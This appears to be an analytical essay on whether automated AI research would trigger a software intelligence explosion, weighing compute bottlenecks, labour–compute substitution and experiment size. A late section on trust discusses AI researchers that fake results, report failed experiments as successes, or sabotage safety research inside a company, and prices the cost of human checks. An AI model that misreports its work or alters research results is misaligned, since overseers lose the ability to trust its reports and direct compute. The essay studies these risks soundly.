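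A later paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives a median estimate that 900 times the labour would at first make software progress 8 times as fast, within a range of 2 to 32. The formula with equal weights gives 30 times at *ρ* = 0, 10 times at −0.2 and 4.8 times at −0.4, so the median fits a *ρ* slightly below −0.2. The paper's own model assumes *ρ* = 0, but its estimate is lower than 30 because it assumes that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, and then uses a cautious range.

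Two of the paper's sources are surveys with rather different results. Forethought's five interviewees guessed overall speed-ups that average about five times, which the paper converts to ten times for software. Their separate guesses for fewer bugs, smaller experiments and other changes combine to 28 times for software. Researchers interviewed for another forecast thought they would work about 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If so, ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips would do six times as much work, ignoring duplication. That is more than the formula gives even at *ρ* = 0, but each researcher judged only their own work, not whether a staff ten times larger would find enough worthwhile things to do.

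### Bob and the abacus

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Davidson's ceilings depend on labour and compute being roughly in balance today. He imagined a world with our compute in which only one person, Bob, works on AI. Bob is as capable as the median employee of an AI company but thinks at a tenth of the speed. With *ρ* at −0.4, the same argument would imply that adding billions of superintelligences to that world would make AI progress only a few times as fast. That would be wrong, because today's AI companies already make progress far more than a few times as fast as Bob would.

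The formula treats its two inputs the same way, so Greenblatt could also reverse the example. If a company had all its present staff but its only compute was a man with an abacus, the same argument would imply that modern chips could make its research only a few times faster.

Davidson replied that one can tell whether labour and compute are in balance. AI companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input is close to useless. In Bob's world nobody would pay for more chips, because Bob could not use the ones he had. The formula can also handle the example if it is applied to today's companies instead of Bob's world. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of its labour. At *ρ* = −0.4 the company is about 1,900 times as fast as Bob, even though unlimited labour could speed it up only another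 sixfold.

This answers the objection that the starting point is arbitrary, but it does not settle where the ceiling is. At equal weights, one percent more labour speeds up progress by half a percent today, whatever the value of *ρ*. High salaries and queues for chips are evidence about *α* because they show that both inputs are valuable now, but not about how quickly labour would lose its value if a company had a hundred times as much.

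Greenblatt drew better evidence about *ρ* from the history of the field. He estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the human labour behind leading AI research had grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If *ρ* were well below zero, adding compute should hardly help by now, because it has become so plentiful relative to labour. At *ρ* = −0.4, a 10,000-fold rise in compute relative to labour should lead companies to spend one-fortieth as much on compute per dollar spent on labour. Greenblatt thought it very clear that compute's share of their budgets had not been shrinking.

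Davidson found this argument persuasive against the simple formula, and it moved him further towards a *ρ* above −0.2. He thought it was weaker if the number of near-frontier experiments is what matters, because that number has grown much less than compute. Greenblatt also allowed that more compute might always speed up research, while more labour might help only up to a point. A sceptic who held this view could accept everything Greenblatt said about the past and still expect a limit to how much extra labour can speed up research.

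### Slow, normal and automated companies

Greenblatt later based an argument for a large speed-up on the comparison with slower researchers. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies with the same total compute but very different staff.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work on AI research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
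| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has hired rapidly | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

The different lengths of time represent different speeds of thought. In one calendar year, staff who think at 50 times human speed do 50 years' worth of thinking, while staff who think at one-fiftieth of human speed do about a week's worth. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore any practical advantage or difficulty in running so many chips for a week or so few for 50 years.

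They guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so they infer that AutomatedCorp should make algorithmic progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. To allow for duplicated work, they increase the staff fivefold in the first step and 50-fold in the second. AutomatedCorp spends a fifth of its compute on running its AI researchers and has the rest for experiments and training.

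*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* makes a shorter version of this argument, pointing out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. The paper still calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

We can infer a large speed-up from a large slowdown only if gaining and losing labour have similar effects. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a case where the effects differ, in which a farmer grows much less wheat with a hundredth of the usual water but hardly benefits from a hundred times the usual amount. The constant-elasticity formula has this asymmetry whenever *ρ* is negative. At *ρ* = −0.4, a company with a hundredth of today's labour would be about 26 times slower, while one with a hundred times today's labour would be only 3.9 times faster. At *ρ* = 0, the first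 would be ten times slower and the second ten times faster. Someone who expects a low ceiling on the speed-up can therefore agree that SlowCorp would make very little progress and still expect AutomatedCorp to be only slightly faster.

Greenblatt and Lifland reply that it would be odd for the returns to labour to fall off exactly at the level of today's human researchers. They imagine aliens who have as much compute as people do but think 50 times as slowly. These aliens could also argue that scarce compute would keep automation from helping much, yet reaching our level would be a huge improvement for them. Unless we have a specific reason to think we are near a limit, we should expect faster thinking to help us too. Davidson's answer about Bob applies here as well, because human researchers complain of a shortage of chips and the slow aliens probably would not, though he did not consider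 that answer conclusive. Even the aliens could use extra compute to search automatically through many designs, and evolution produced intelligence with hardly any thought.

One commenter objected that SlowCorp seems so slow partly because its methods do not suit its conditions. It has 625,000 chips per researcher but only a week, which is too short for an ordinary pre-training run. A company that had always worked under such conditions would have learned to train models in a day and to automate its searches. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much. AutomatedCorp would have plenty of thinking time to adapt its own methods, so the part of SlowCorp's slowness that comes from unsuitable methods is no reason to expect a matching gain from automation. This seems to me the most damaging objection in the thread, because it undermines the guess of one tenth on which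 the rest of the argument depends.

Another commenter worried that 1,000 research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt answered that even with a severe penalty for working in parallel, having 50 times as many researchers would be worth about as much as making them five times as fast. The AI researchers would also think 50 times as fast, which requires no extra coordination, but they would still have to wait for their experiments. A third participant expected steeply diminishing returns from giving researchers more time to think between experiments.

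Data from AI companies have not resolved the disagreement. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. A company with enough AI researchers could instead give some teams a hundred times as much labour as others, but the same number of chips for experiments. With equal weights on labour and compute, the teams with more labour should progress ten times as fast as the others if *ρ* is 0, six times if it is −0.2 and about four times if it is −0.4.

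## Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

The ceilings in the constant-elasticity formula apply when experiment compute stays at its present level. But the same chips can run more experiments if each one needs less compute. Whether experiments can shrink in this way depends on how large they must be to give useful results.

### The same chips in two cases

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of experiment compute a month, and its largest training run takes another 1,000. If small trials reliably predict what works at full size, a useful trial only has to train a model to a modest, fixed level of capability. If each trial takes 10 units, the company can run 100 a month. When its researchers find methods that halve the compute needed for any given capability, a trial takes 5 units and the company can run 200 a month. After three halvings in total, it can run 800 a month on the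 same chips.

Now suppose an experiment is informative only if it is near-frontier, meaning its size is a substantial fraction of the largest current training runs. If a useful trial has to be a tenth the size of the largest run, it takes 100 units and the company can run 10 a month. Better methods do not change the number of trials, because the company uses them to train a more capable model on the same 1,000 units, and a tenth of that run is still 100 units. If the largest run grows fourfold while experiment compute stays fixed, the company can run an average of only 2.5 trials a month.

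The company could avoid this limit for a while by not making its largest model more capable. After one halving, that model would take 500 units and a near-frontier trial 50, so the company could run 20 trials. But methods chosen this way may fail when the company returns to larger models.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses two major obstacles to such an explosion. One is that a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of experiments in parallel. The paper concludes that there are plausible ways around this limit. How well they work depends largely on how much experiments must grow with the largest models.

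### An estimate from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu studied how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as prices changed, and their two models produced opposite results. Their data cover OpenAI for 2016–2024, DeepMind for 2014–2024, Anthropic for 2022–2024 and DeepSeek for 2023–2024.

They assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of human labour and research compute for the research it wants to do. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company buys more compute per employee, and it buys much more if compute is a good replacement for labour. Their baseline model is

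ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + constant,

where *K* is research compute, *H* the number of employees, *w* the wage, *r* the price of compute and *σ* the elasticity of substitution. The constant can differ between companies. On a graph of compute per employee against relative prices, with both axes logarithmic, *σ* is the slope of the line.

Their other model replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is proportional to the company's research compute divided by its training compute. These experiments need more compute as the largest models grow, so each one can become more expensive even while chips get cheaper.

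The same facts can imply very different elasticities in the two models. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute halves, and a company's largest training run and its research compute per employee both grow fourfold. In the baseline model, the company responds to the halved price by using four times as much compute per employee, so the elasticity is 2. In the near-frontier model, each experiment costs twice as much, because it needs four times the compute at half the price. The company runs as many experiments per employee as before despite the higher cost, so the elasticity is zero.

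The estimates differ just as sharply. The table gives them with standard errors in brackets, using the measure meant to allow for errors in the data.

| Data | Elasticity in the baseline model | Elasticity in the near-frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
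| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Chip prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding labour doesn't speed up research unless near-frontier experiments also increase. If it is 2.58, there is no limit to how much labour alone can speed up research. With equal weights on labour and compute, a company would then need only about 11 times the labour to do research five times as fast.

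The estimates are very uncertain even within each model. A 95 percent interval based on these errors runs from about 1.3 to 3.9 in the baseline model and has an upper end of about 0.7 in the near-frontier model. The near-frontier result is therefore barely compatible with the manufacturing estimate, which allows a sixfold speed-up. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating chip prices differently lowers the baseline estimate from far above 1 to slightly below it.

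### Why the estimate settles little

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year, and warn that doing so could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong.

With a fixed ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. Once the near-frontier model adjusts for training compute, only headcount can still vary with prices, so the result mainly reflects that companies did not hire fewer people when wages rose relative to chip prices. The model explains 98 percent of the variation, but this is partly automatic because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

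Headcount is a rough measure because it includes sales and office staff and, like the estimates from other industries, doesn't account for smarter or faster workers.

One reader calculated that the method implies OpenAI used about $30 million of research compute in 2023 and 2024 together, although it spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that the gap would not bias the estimate if the data were too low by an unrelated factor, but agreed that it should make people less confident.

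There is no decisive reason to prefer either model. The baseline model has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. In an online discussion of their work, the two economists said that they would choose the near-frontier model if they had to, but that this test was far from airtight. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both economists, still called the findings inconclusive in September 2026, partly because nobody knows whether larger training runs require more experiment compute.

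The discussion also revealed that the baseline model counts chips without allowing for better algorithms. If small trials are informative, an algorithm that doubles efficiency lets researchers do twice as much experimentation per chip-hour. In the example above, effective compute per employee would then have grown eightfold instead of fourfold, and its price would have fallen to a quarter instead of a half, giving an elasticity of 1.5 instead of 2. Allowing for better algorithms therefore brings a high estimate closer to 1.

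The correction matters even more for predictions. In the original baseline model, an elasticity below 1 means that AI research can accelerate by itself only if it would also have done so with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If doubling the efficiency of algorithms instead doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments a company can run, neither input holds back the other. Progress can then accelerate at any elasticity, provided that new ideas do not become too hard to find. In the near-frontier model, the gain in experiments cancels out because better algorithms also make the largest model more capable. So for a company with a fixed number of chips, the required size of experiments may matter more than how well labour can replace experiments.

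### Methods that pay off at scale

A company that relies on small trials will miss the most valuable methods if those methods look unimpressive in small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which methods had made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 over that period.

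Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, swapped components for older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform equally well. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to the modern design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. The separate reductions multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for methods they did not test raised the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

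Most of the missing gains appeared when the researchers varied the size of the models. Before 2017, many language models used the LSTM, a design that processes text one word at a time. It was replaced by the Transformer, which today's models use. In the experiments, ten times the compute removed 19 percent of the Transformer's remaining avoidable error but only 14 percent of the LSTM's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. At these rates of improvement, the Transformer's advantage grows about 3.6-fold with every hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Extrapolating to the compute used in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage.

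Another gain that depends on scale came from dividing training compute differently between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. At 2023 scale, following the later advice reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 3.7.

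Altogether, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, or nearly 12 doublings. More than 10 of those doublings come from the Transformer and the new division of compute between model size and data. At a very small scale, the total gain over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

The exact figures depend on a long extrapolation. The models had at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and a typical large run of 2023 used many thousands of times as much compute as any of them. If the difference between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with performance at the smallest scale held fixed. But the two changes that depend on scale provided most of the gain throughout this range.

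### What this means for small trials

Small experiments can still be useful. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper slope in three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip several generations old. A company that compares slopes across several small sizes can therefore learn more than one that tests at a single size. But the researchers already knew which designs to compare, and their wide range for the total gain shows how imprecise such a forecast can be.

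The 2020 advice from Kaplan and colleagues is a clearer example of how small trials can mislead. They also fitted trends to trial runs, but later work found that they had misjudged the best division of compute between model size and training data, partly because their models were small. Within the sizes they tested, their advice became nearly as good as the later advice as models grew, but it became much worse at larger sizes. More trials at the original sizes would not necessarily have exposed the mistake, however many were run.

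Many smaller improvements are easier to test. Undoing four changes to the Transformer since 2017 hardly affected how fast performance improved with compute, so a small trial would have predicted their value fairly well. But all the tested changes of this kind together contributed only a factor of 2.6 at 2023 scale. Researchers could find many such improvements without near-frontier experiments and still miss the few methods that matter most. Epoch AI similarly describes how some methods that help large models bring little benefit to small ones or make them worse, so small trials would lead researchers to reject them.

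Past progress may therefore exaggerate what researchers could achieve with fixed compute. Suppose a company trains ever larger Transformers without inventing anything new. Its models would become about 63 percent more efficient every year compared with LSTMs of matching performance, but would not improve at all compared with ordinary Transformers. A surge on a fixed stock of chips would lose this gain, because it comes from training larger models.

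Cunningham and colleagues agree that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large models, and illustrate an extreme version with the formula

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the company trains with more compute.

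However, they also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because companies were scaling up. A researcher who expects ten times the compute next year has little reason to look for methods that work only at today's scale. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might look for ways to make small runs more useful, as academic groups already do to some extent. In that case, the history of AI would not show what a company could achieve by redirecting its research.

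The experiments don't rule out this possibility, because Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested components that became standard in modern models. They would have missed methods that helped only small models and fell out of use. Epoch AI offers DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress under limited compute. DeepSeek trained the model using 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months on 2,000 chips, while American export controls restricted its access to the best chips. But DeepSeek could also learn from research at companies with more compute, which a company at the frontier can't do as much.

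So these findings could make an intelligence explosion either more or less likely, depending on the rest of the model, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) concludes.

### Whether near-frontier experiments became rarer

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues from history that near-frontier experiments are not a strict bottleneck. They became rarer over about ten years, but algorithmic progress did not slow down, as it should have if it depended on their number. In his reply to Greenblatt, he made a weaker claim, saying only that the number of near-frontier experiments had grown much less than compute.

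The argument depends on how fast research compute grew compared with the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips recently grew about 3.3-fold. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold for the training compute of notable models.

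The table shows what different combinations imply if they hold for ten years and research staff double every year, a rate at the low end of recent estimates of total staff growth at leading companies. The last two columns apply the constant-elasticity formula, with equal starting weights and near-frontier experiments in place of compute.

| Yearly growth of research compute | Yearly growth of frontier training runs | Near-frontier experiments after ten years | Research effort if *ρ* is −0.4 | Research effort if *ρ* is 0 |
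|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 4.5 times | 0.045 times | 0.24 times | 6.8 times |
| 4 times | 5 times | 0.11 times | 0.57 times | 10 times |
| 4 times | 4.1 times | 0.78 times | 3.9 times | 28 times |

Davidson's argument is strong if near-frontier experiments became as rare as in the first row. At *ρ* = −0.4, research effort would then have fallen by three quarters despite a thousandfold increase in staff, and progress should have slowed noticeably. In the last row, the number of near-frontier experiments hardly changes, and effort rises almost fourfold even at *ρ* = −0.4. Steady progress would then be unsurprising, since each new improvement tends to take more effort than the last. Whether the history counts against a low ceiling therefore depends on a modest difference in growth rates, compounded over ten years.

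The evidence from recent years is just as ambiguous. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year has 32 times as much after two and a half years. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, so by the end of that period such a company could have run at least ten times as many experiments near the size of leading models. But if the very largest training runs define the frontier, the number of experiments it could run near that size would have fallen by more than 40 percent, because those runs grew fivefold a year.

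The claim that progress did not slow is also uncertain. Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress from improvements that more training compute does not explain. If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, this measure keeps rising as companies train larger models, even if researchers discover less. A shortage of near-frontier experiments could therefore have held back new discoveries without a visible slowdown. Researchers could also have become better at predicting large-scale results from experiments far below the frontier, which would have hidden the shortage's effect.

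Davidson's argument still counts against the strictest view, that progress rises and falls directly with the number of near-frontier experiments. It gives much weaker support to the claim that AI researchers could make progress several times faster with that number fixed.

### Tests that could separate the two cases

A company could answer much of this with its own experiments. Besides choosing compute budgets at random, Ho and Whitfill propose testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If the algorithms usually do, compute is less of a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a test at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, so very few organisations could do it.

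Suppose a company gives randomly chosen teams ten times as much compute as the others, and those teams find twice as many improvements. This shows that compute helps, but not whether it helped by letting teams run more trials or larger ones. To find out, the company could give every team the same number of chip-hours, allow only some of them to run large trials, and then test all the resulting methods at full scale.

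Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly vary both labour and experiment compute across teams. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. However, the result would apply only to the AI researchers available at the time. A model with poor research taste might waste extra experiments, or gain little from extra time to think, when a better model would not.

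Their cheapest proposal is to survey research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, twice the compute and the same researchers, and twice as much of both. The last answer provides a baseline that already accounts for duplicated work.

Suppose labour and compute have equal weights, and doubling both would double the pace of research. If neither can replace the other at all, doubling only one does not raise the pace. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 or 1, it raises the pace by about 40 percent, and at 2.58 by only 47 percent. The survey could therefore rule out the case of no substitution without establishing whether the pace has a ceiling at six times its present level. Asking about larger changes would distinguish the possibilities better, but managers have less experience of such changes.

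In July 2026 METR published a related test, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR compared the agents' cost, including inference and experiments, with the cost of human labour, which it estimated at roughly $2,500 per 1 percent of speed-up. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

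That money paid for experiments as well as inference, so the agents were probably stopped by a lack of good ideas rather than a shortage of chips. But METR did not vary the two kinds of spending separately, the agents' cost curve came from a single run, and the model is so small that the result is weak evidence about near-frontier experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to measuring substitution when they had an AI researcher reason for longer to save experiment compute, but each of their experiments used a single chip. Neither test divided labour and compute at random, as economists have asked. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed field experiments inside leading AI companies as future work.

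## How trust in AI researchers changes who gets compute

Helm-Burger's fifth premise was that people will more readily trust AI researchers with experiment compute as these systems become more competent. Whoever allocates the compute needs to believe that the experiments will be worth the compute they use, and that the AI researcher will report the results honestly and stay within its task. A system can deserve one kind of trust without the other, since it might report pointless experiments accurately or fake the results of well-chosen ones.

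Helm-Burger mentioned only the risk of waste through incompetence. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its staff use heavily for coding and generating data, considers how such a model could cause harm by misbehaving inside the company, for example by altering the results of safety research.

An honest AI researcher can still mislead a manager who relies on its reports. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses AI systems that research how to make later AI systems behave as people intend. Besides deliberate sabotage, it warns of systematic errors, where the research looks convincing but contains critical mistakes that neither people nor AI systems notice. A manager who relies on such research may lose as much as one who relies on a lie.

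### What an AI proposal has to beat

A company short of chips can give compute to an AI researcher's proposal when its expected value per chip-hour, after accounting for the effort of checking it, is higher than that of the best human proposal still without compute.

As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 10 human proposals succeeds and 1 in 20 AI proposals does. Every experiment takes 100 chip-hours, and every success is worth the same. The company then uses 1,000 chip-hours for each successful human proposal and 2,000 for each successful AI proposal.

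Suppose that every proposal starts with a pilot that uses 10 chip-hours and stops 60 percent of the failures and none of the successes. Of 100 AI proposals, 95 would fail, and the pilots would stop 57 of those. The other 43 proposals go on to the full experiment, so the average AI proposal uses 10 + 43 = 53 chip-hours. The average human proposal uses 56, because fewer human proposals are failures. Each success then takes 1,060 chip-hours for an AI researcher and 560 for a person. Pilots reduce the compute wasted on failures for both, but the AI researcher is still about half as productive per chip-hour as the person.

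The average AI proposal may get chips even if it is less promising than the average human proposal, because it only has to beat the best human proposal still waiting for chips. If the company has already given chips to its staff's better ideas, the best one left might have a 1 in 25 chance of success. With a pilot, such ideas take 1,310 chip-hours per success, so the average AI proposal is a better use of the next free chips.

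The cost of checking results can reverse this. If a researcher costs $150 an hour and a chip-hour costs $2.50, an hour of the researcher's time costs as much as 60 chip-hours. Spending five hours checking each reported success would then add the equivalent of 300 chip-hours per check. If the AI researcher also reports a quarter of its completed failures as successes, people have to check almost three times as many results to find the same number of real successes.

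| Source of the proposals | Chip-hours of experiments per success | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Average human proposal | 560 | 860 |
| Average AI proposal, honest reports | 1,060 | 1,360 |
| Best human proposals left unfunded | 1,310 | 1,610 |
| Average AI proposal, a quarter of completed failures reported as successes | 1,060 | 1,930 |

The AI researcher gets the chips only if its reports are honest, even though its ideas are equally good either way. This comparison assumes that the checks catch every false report. If the checks miss one and the company repeats the experiment with a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, it wastes about 10,000 chip-hours, enough to test almost 190 AI proposals.

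The cost of human review also affects which experiments a company should delegate. An hour spent reviewing a plan costs six times as much as a 10-hour pilot, so it makes sense to let the AI researcher run the pilot without review. The same hour adds less than one percent to the cost of a 10,000-hour experiment, so someone should almost always review that plan first. AI researchers would therefore be allowed to run small experiments without review long before large ones, even if they were equally good at both.

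### Anthropic's comparison of research decisions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the company's models with its staff at choosing what to do next. Anthropic reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It then showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher proposed the better next step.

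Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

The improvement between models is informative, but the comparison with people favors the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. A footnote reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 percent of them. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, over two thirds of the staff's decisions would have to be of the weaker kind for the model to choose better than the staff more than half the time.

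A model like this could still be useful as a second opinion, since asking it takes very little compute. But nobody knows at the time which decisions will turn out to be detours, so the company cannot hand over only the ones where the model does better. Choosing the next step in a debugging session is also a much smaller decision than choosing which experiment should get a thousand chips. Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end.

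### Two papers their original authors rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when data in tables has changed in character. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for inference and separate credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. One paper received 2 out of 6 and the other received 1, both clear rejections.

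The agents did all the engineering without help. They fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of chip-hours without trouble. Their first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled those the original authors started with.

The agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, got weak results and abandoned the ambitious ideas for narrower ones. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When other AI systems criticised the work in reviews, the agents mostly added caveats. Both finished with more than half of their inference budget unused.

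This matters for the funding rule because the hypothetical pilot never stopped a good idea. Suppose it also stops half of the ideas that would have succeeded. The average AI proposal then uses 50.5 chip-hours and succeeds one time in 40, so each success takes 2,020 chip-hours, slightly more than with no pilots. An AI researcher that runs small but badly designed tests can waste compute without running a large experiment.

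Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The agent found a more realistic dataset but again produced no new contribution. It also managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It had used most of the money by the time it started scaling up a candidate solution.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Several members of the core team were also already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. But the faults are specific, and the AI reviewers found many of the same ones and never accepted a draft in the agents' own review. If AI systems can recognise poor research more reliably than they can avoid it, a company could use them to turn down weak proposals before allocating chips to them. The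 study cannot establish that they have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

### Interns and independent researchers

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) describes the company's next goal, for March 2028, as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

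Agents at OpenAI generally succeeded more often in July than in January, at several levels of difficulty. But people had to step in during more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks, and harder tasks needed more steering, so the success rate measures how well people and agents work together. It supports giving compute to researchers who use agents, but is weak evidence of what an agent would do on its own with the same chips.

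An AI intern also does not need its own compute budget, because the person who sets its task has already decided that the experiment is worth running. Helm-Burger's premise concerns the later stage, when the AI researcher makes that decision.

### Cheap trials with an automatic score

AI researchers do much better when a computer can score every attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents running Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults of language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour on one chip, and an automatic evaluation then scored the result on several tests of the fault.

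The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At roughly $4 an hour per agent, five agents cost about $128 in inference over that time, less than the $150 that Chen and colleagues paid a human researcher for one hour.

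Chen and colleagues stress that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's general abilities intact, so the human baseline there was weak.

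Still, 150 half-hour attempts use only about 75 chip-hours. If each failure costs a dollar or two and the score reliably identifies the success, an AI researcher can afford to fail 149 times, so its research taste hardly matters. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results either, which suggests that the company would gain little from having a person choose the direction on problems like these.

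The same approach is much less attractive when each attempt takes a thousand chips for a week, or when the score from a small trial does not carry over to a larger scale. In an earlier project described by Anthropic, agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Using roughly $18,000 of compute, they recovered 97 percent of the performance lost through weak supervision, compared with about 23 percent for two people working for a week. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A manager who extended the agents' budget because of their score would have been paying for a method that did not yet work on the models the company needed it for.

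### When more spending on agents stops paying

Even a successful AI researcher can run out of useful things to do. METR (2026) proposes measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than human researchers only below that budget.

METR used this measure in a test on the NanoGPT contest. The agents started from a version that volunteers had already improved 78 times. METR estimated that each further 1 percent of speed would cost $2,500, based on about 16 hours of human work. Each of six models could spend up to $10,000 over five days. When METR re-ran their solutions many times, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest.

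These figures depend heavily on the cost of human progress. If a 1 percent improvement costs people $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The speedups are easier to interpret. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, which METR considers equivalent to one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer would accept only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said they would be less useful for other models.

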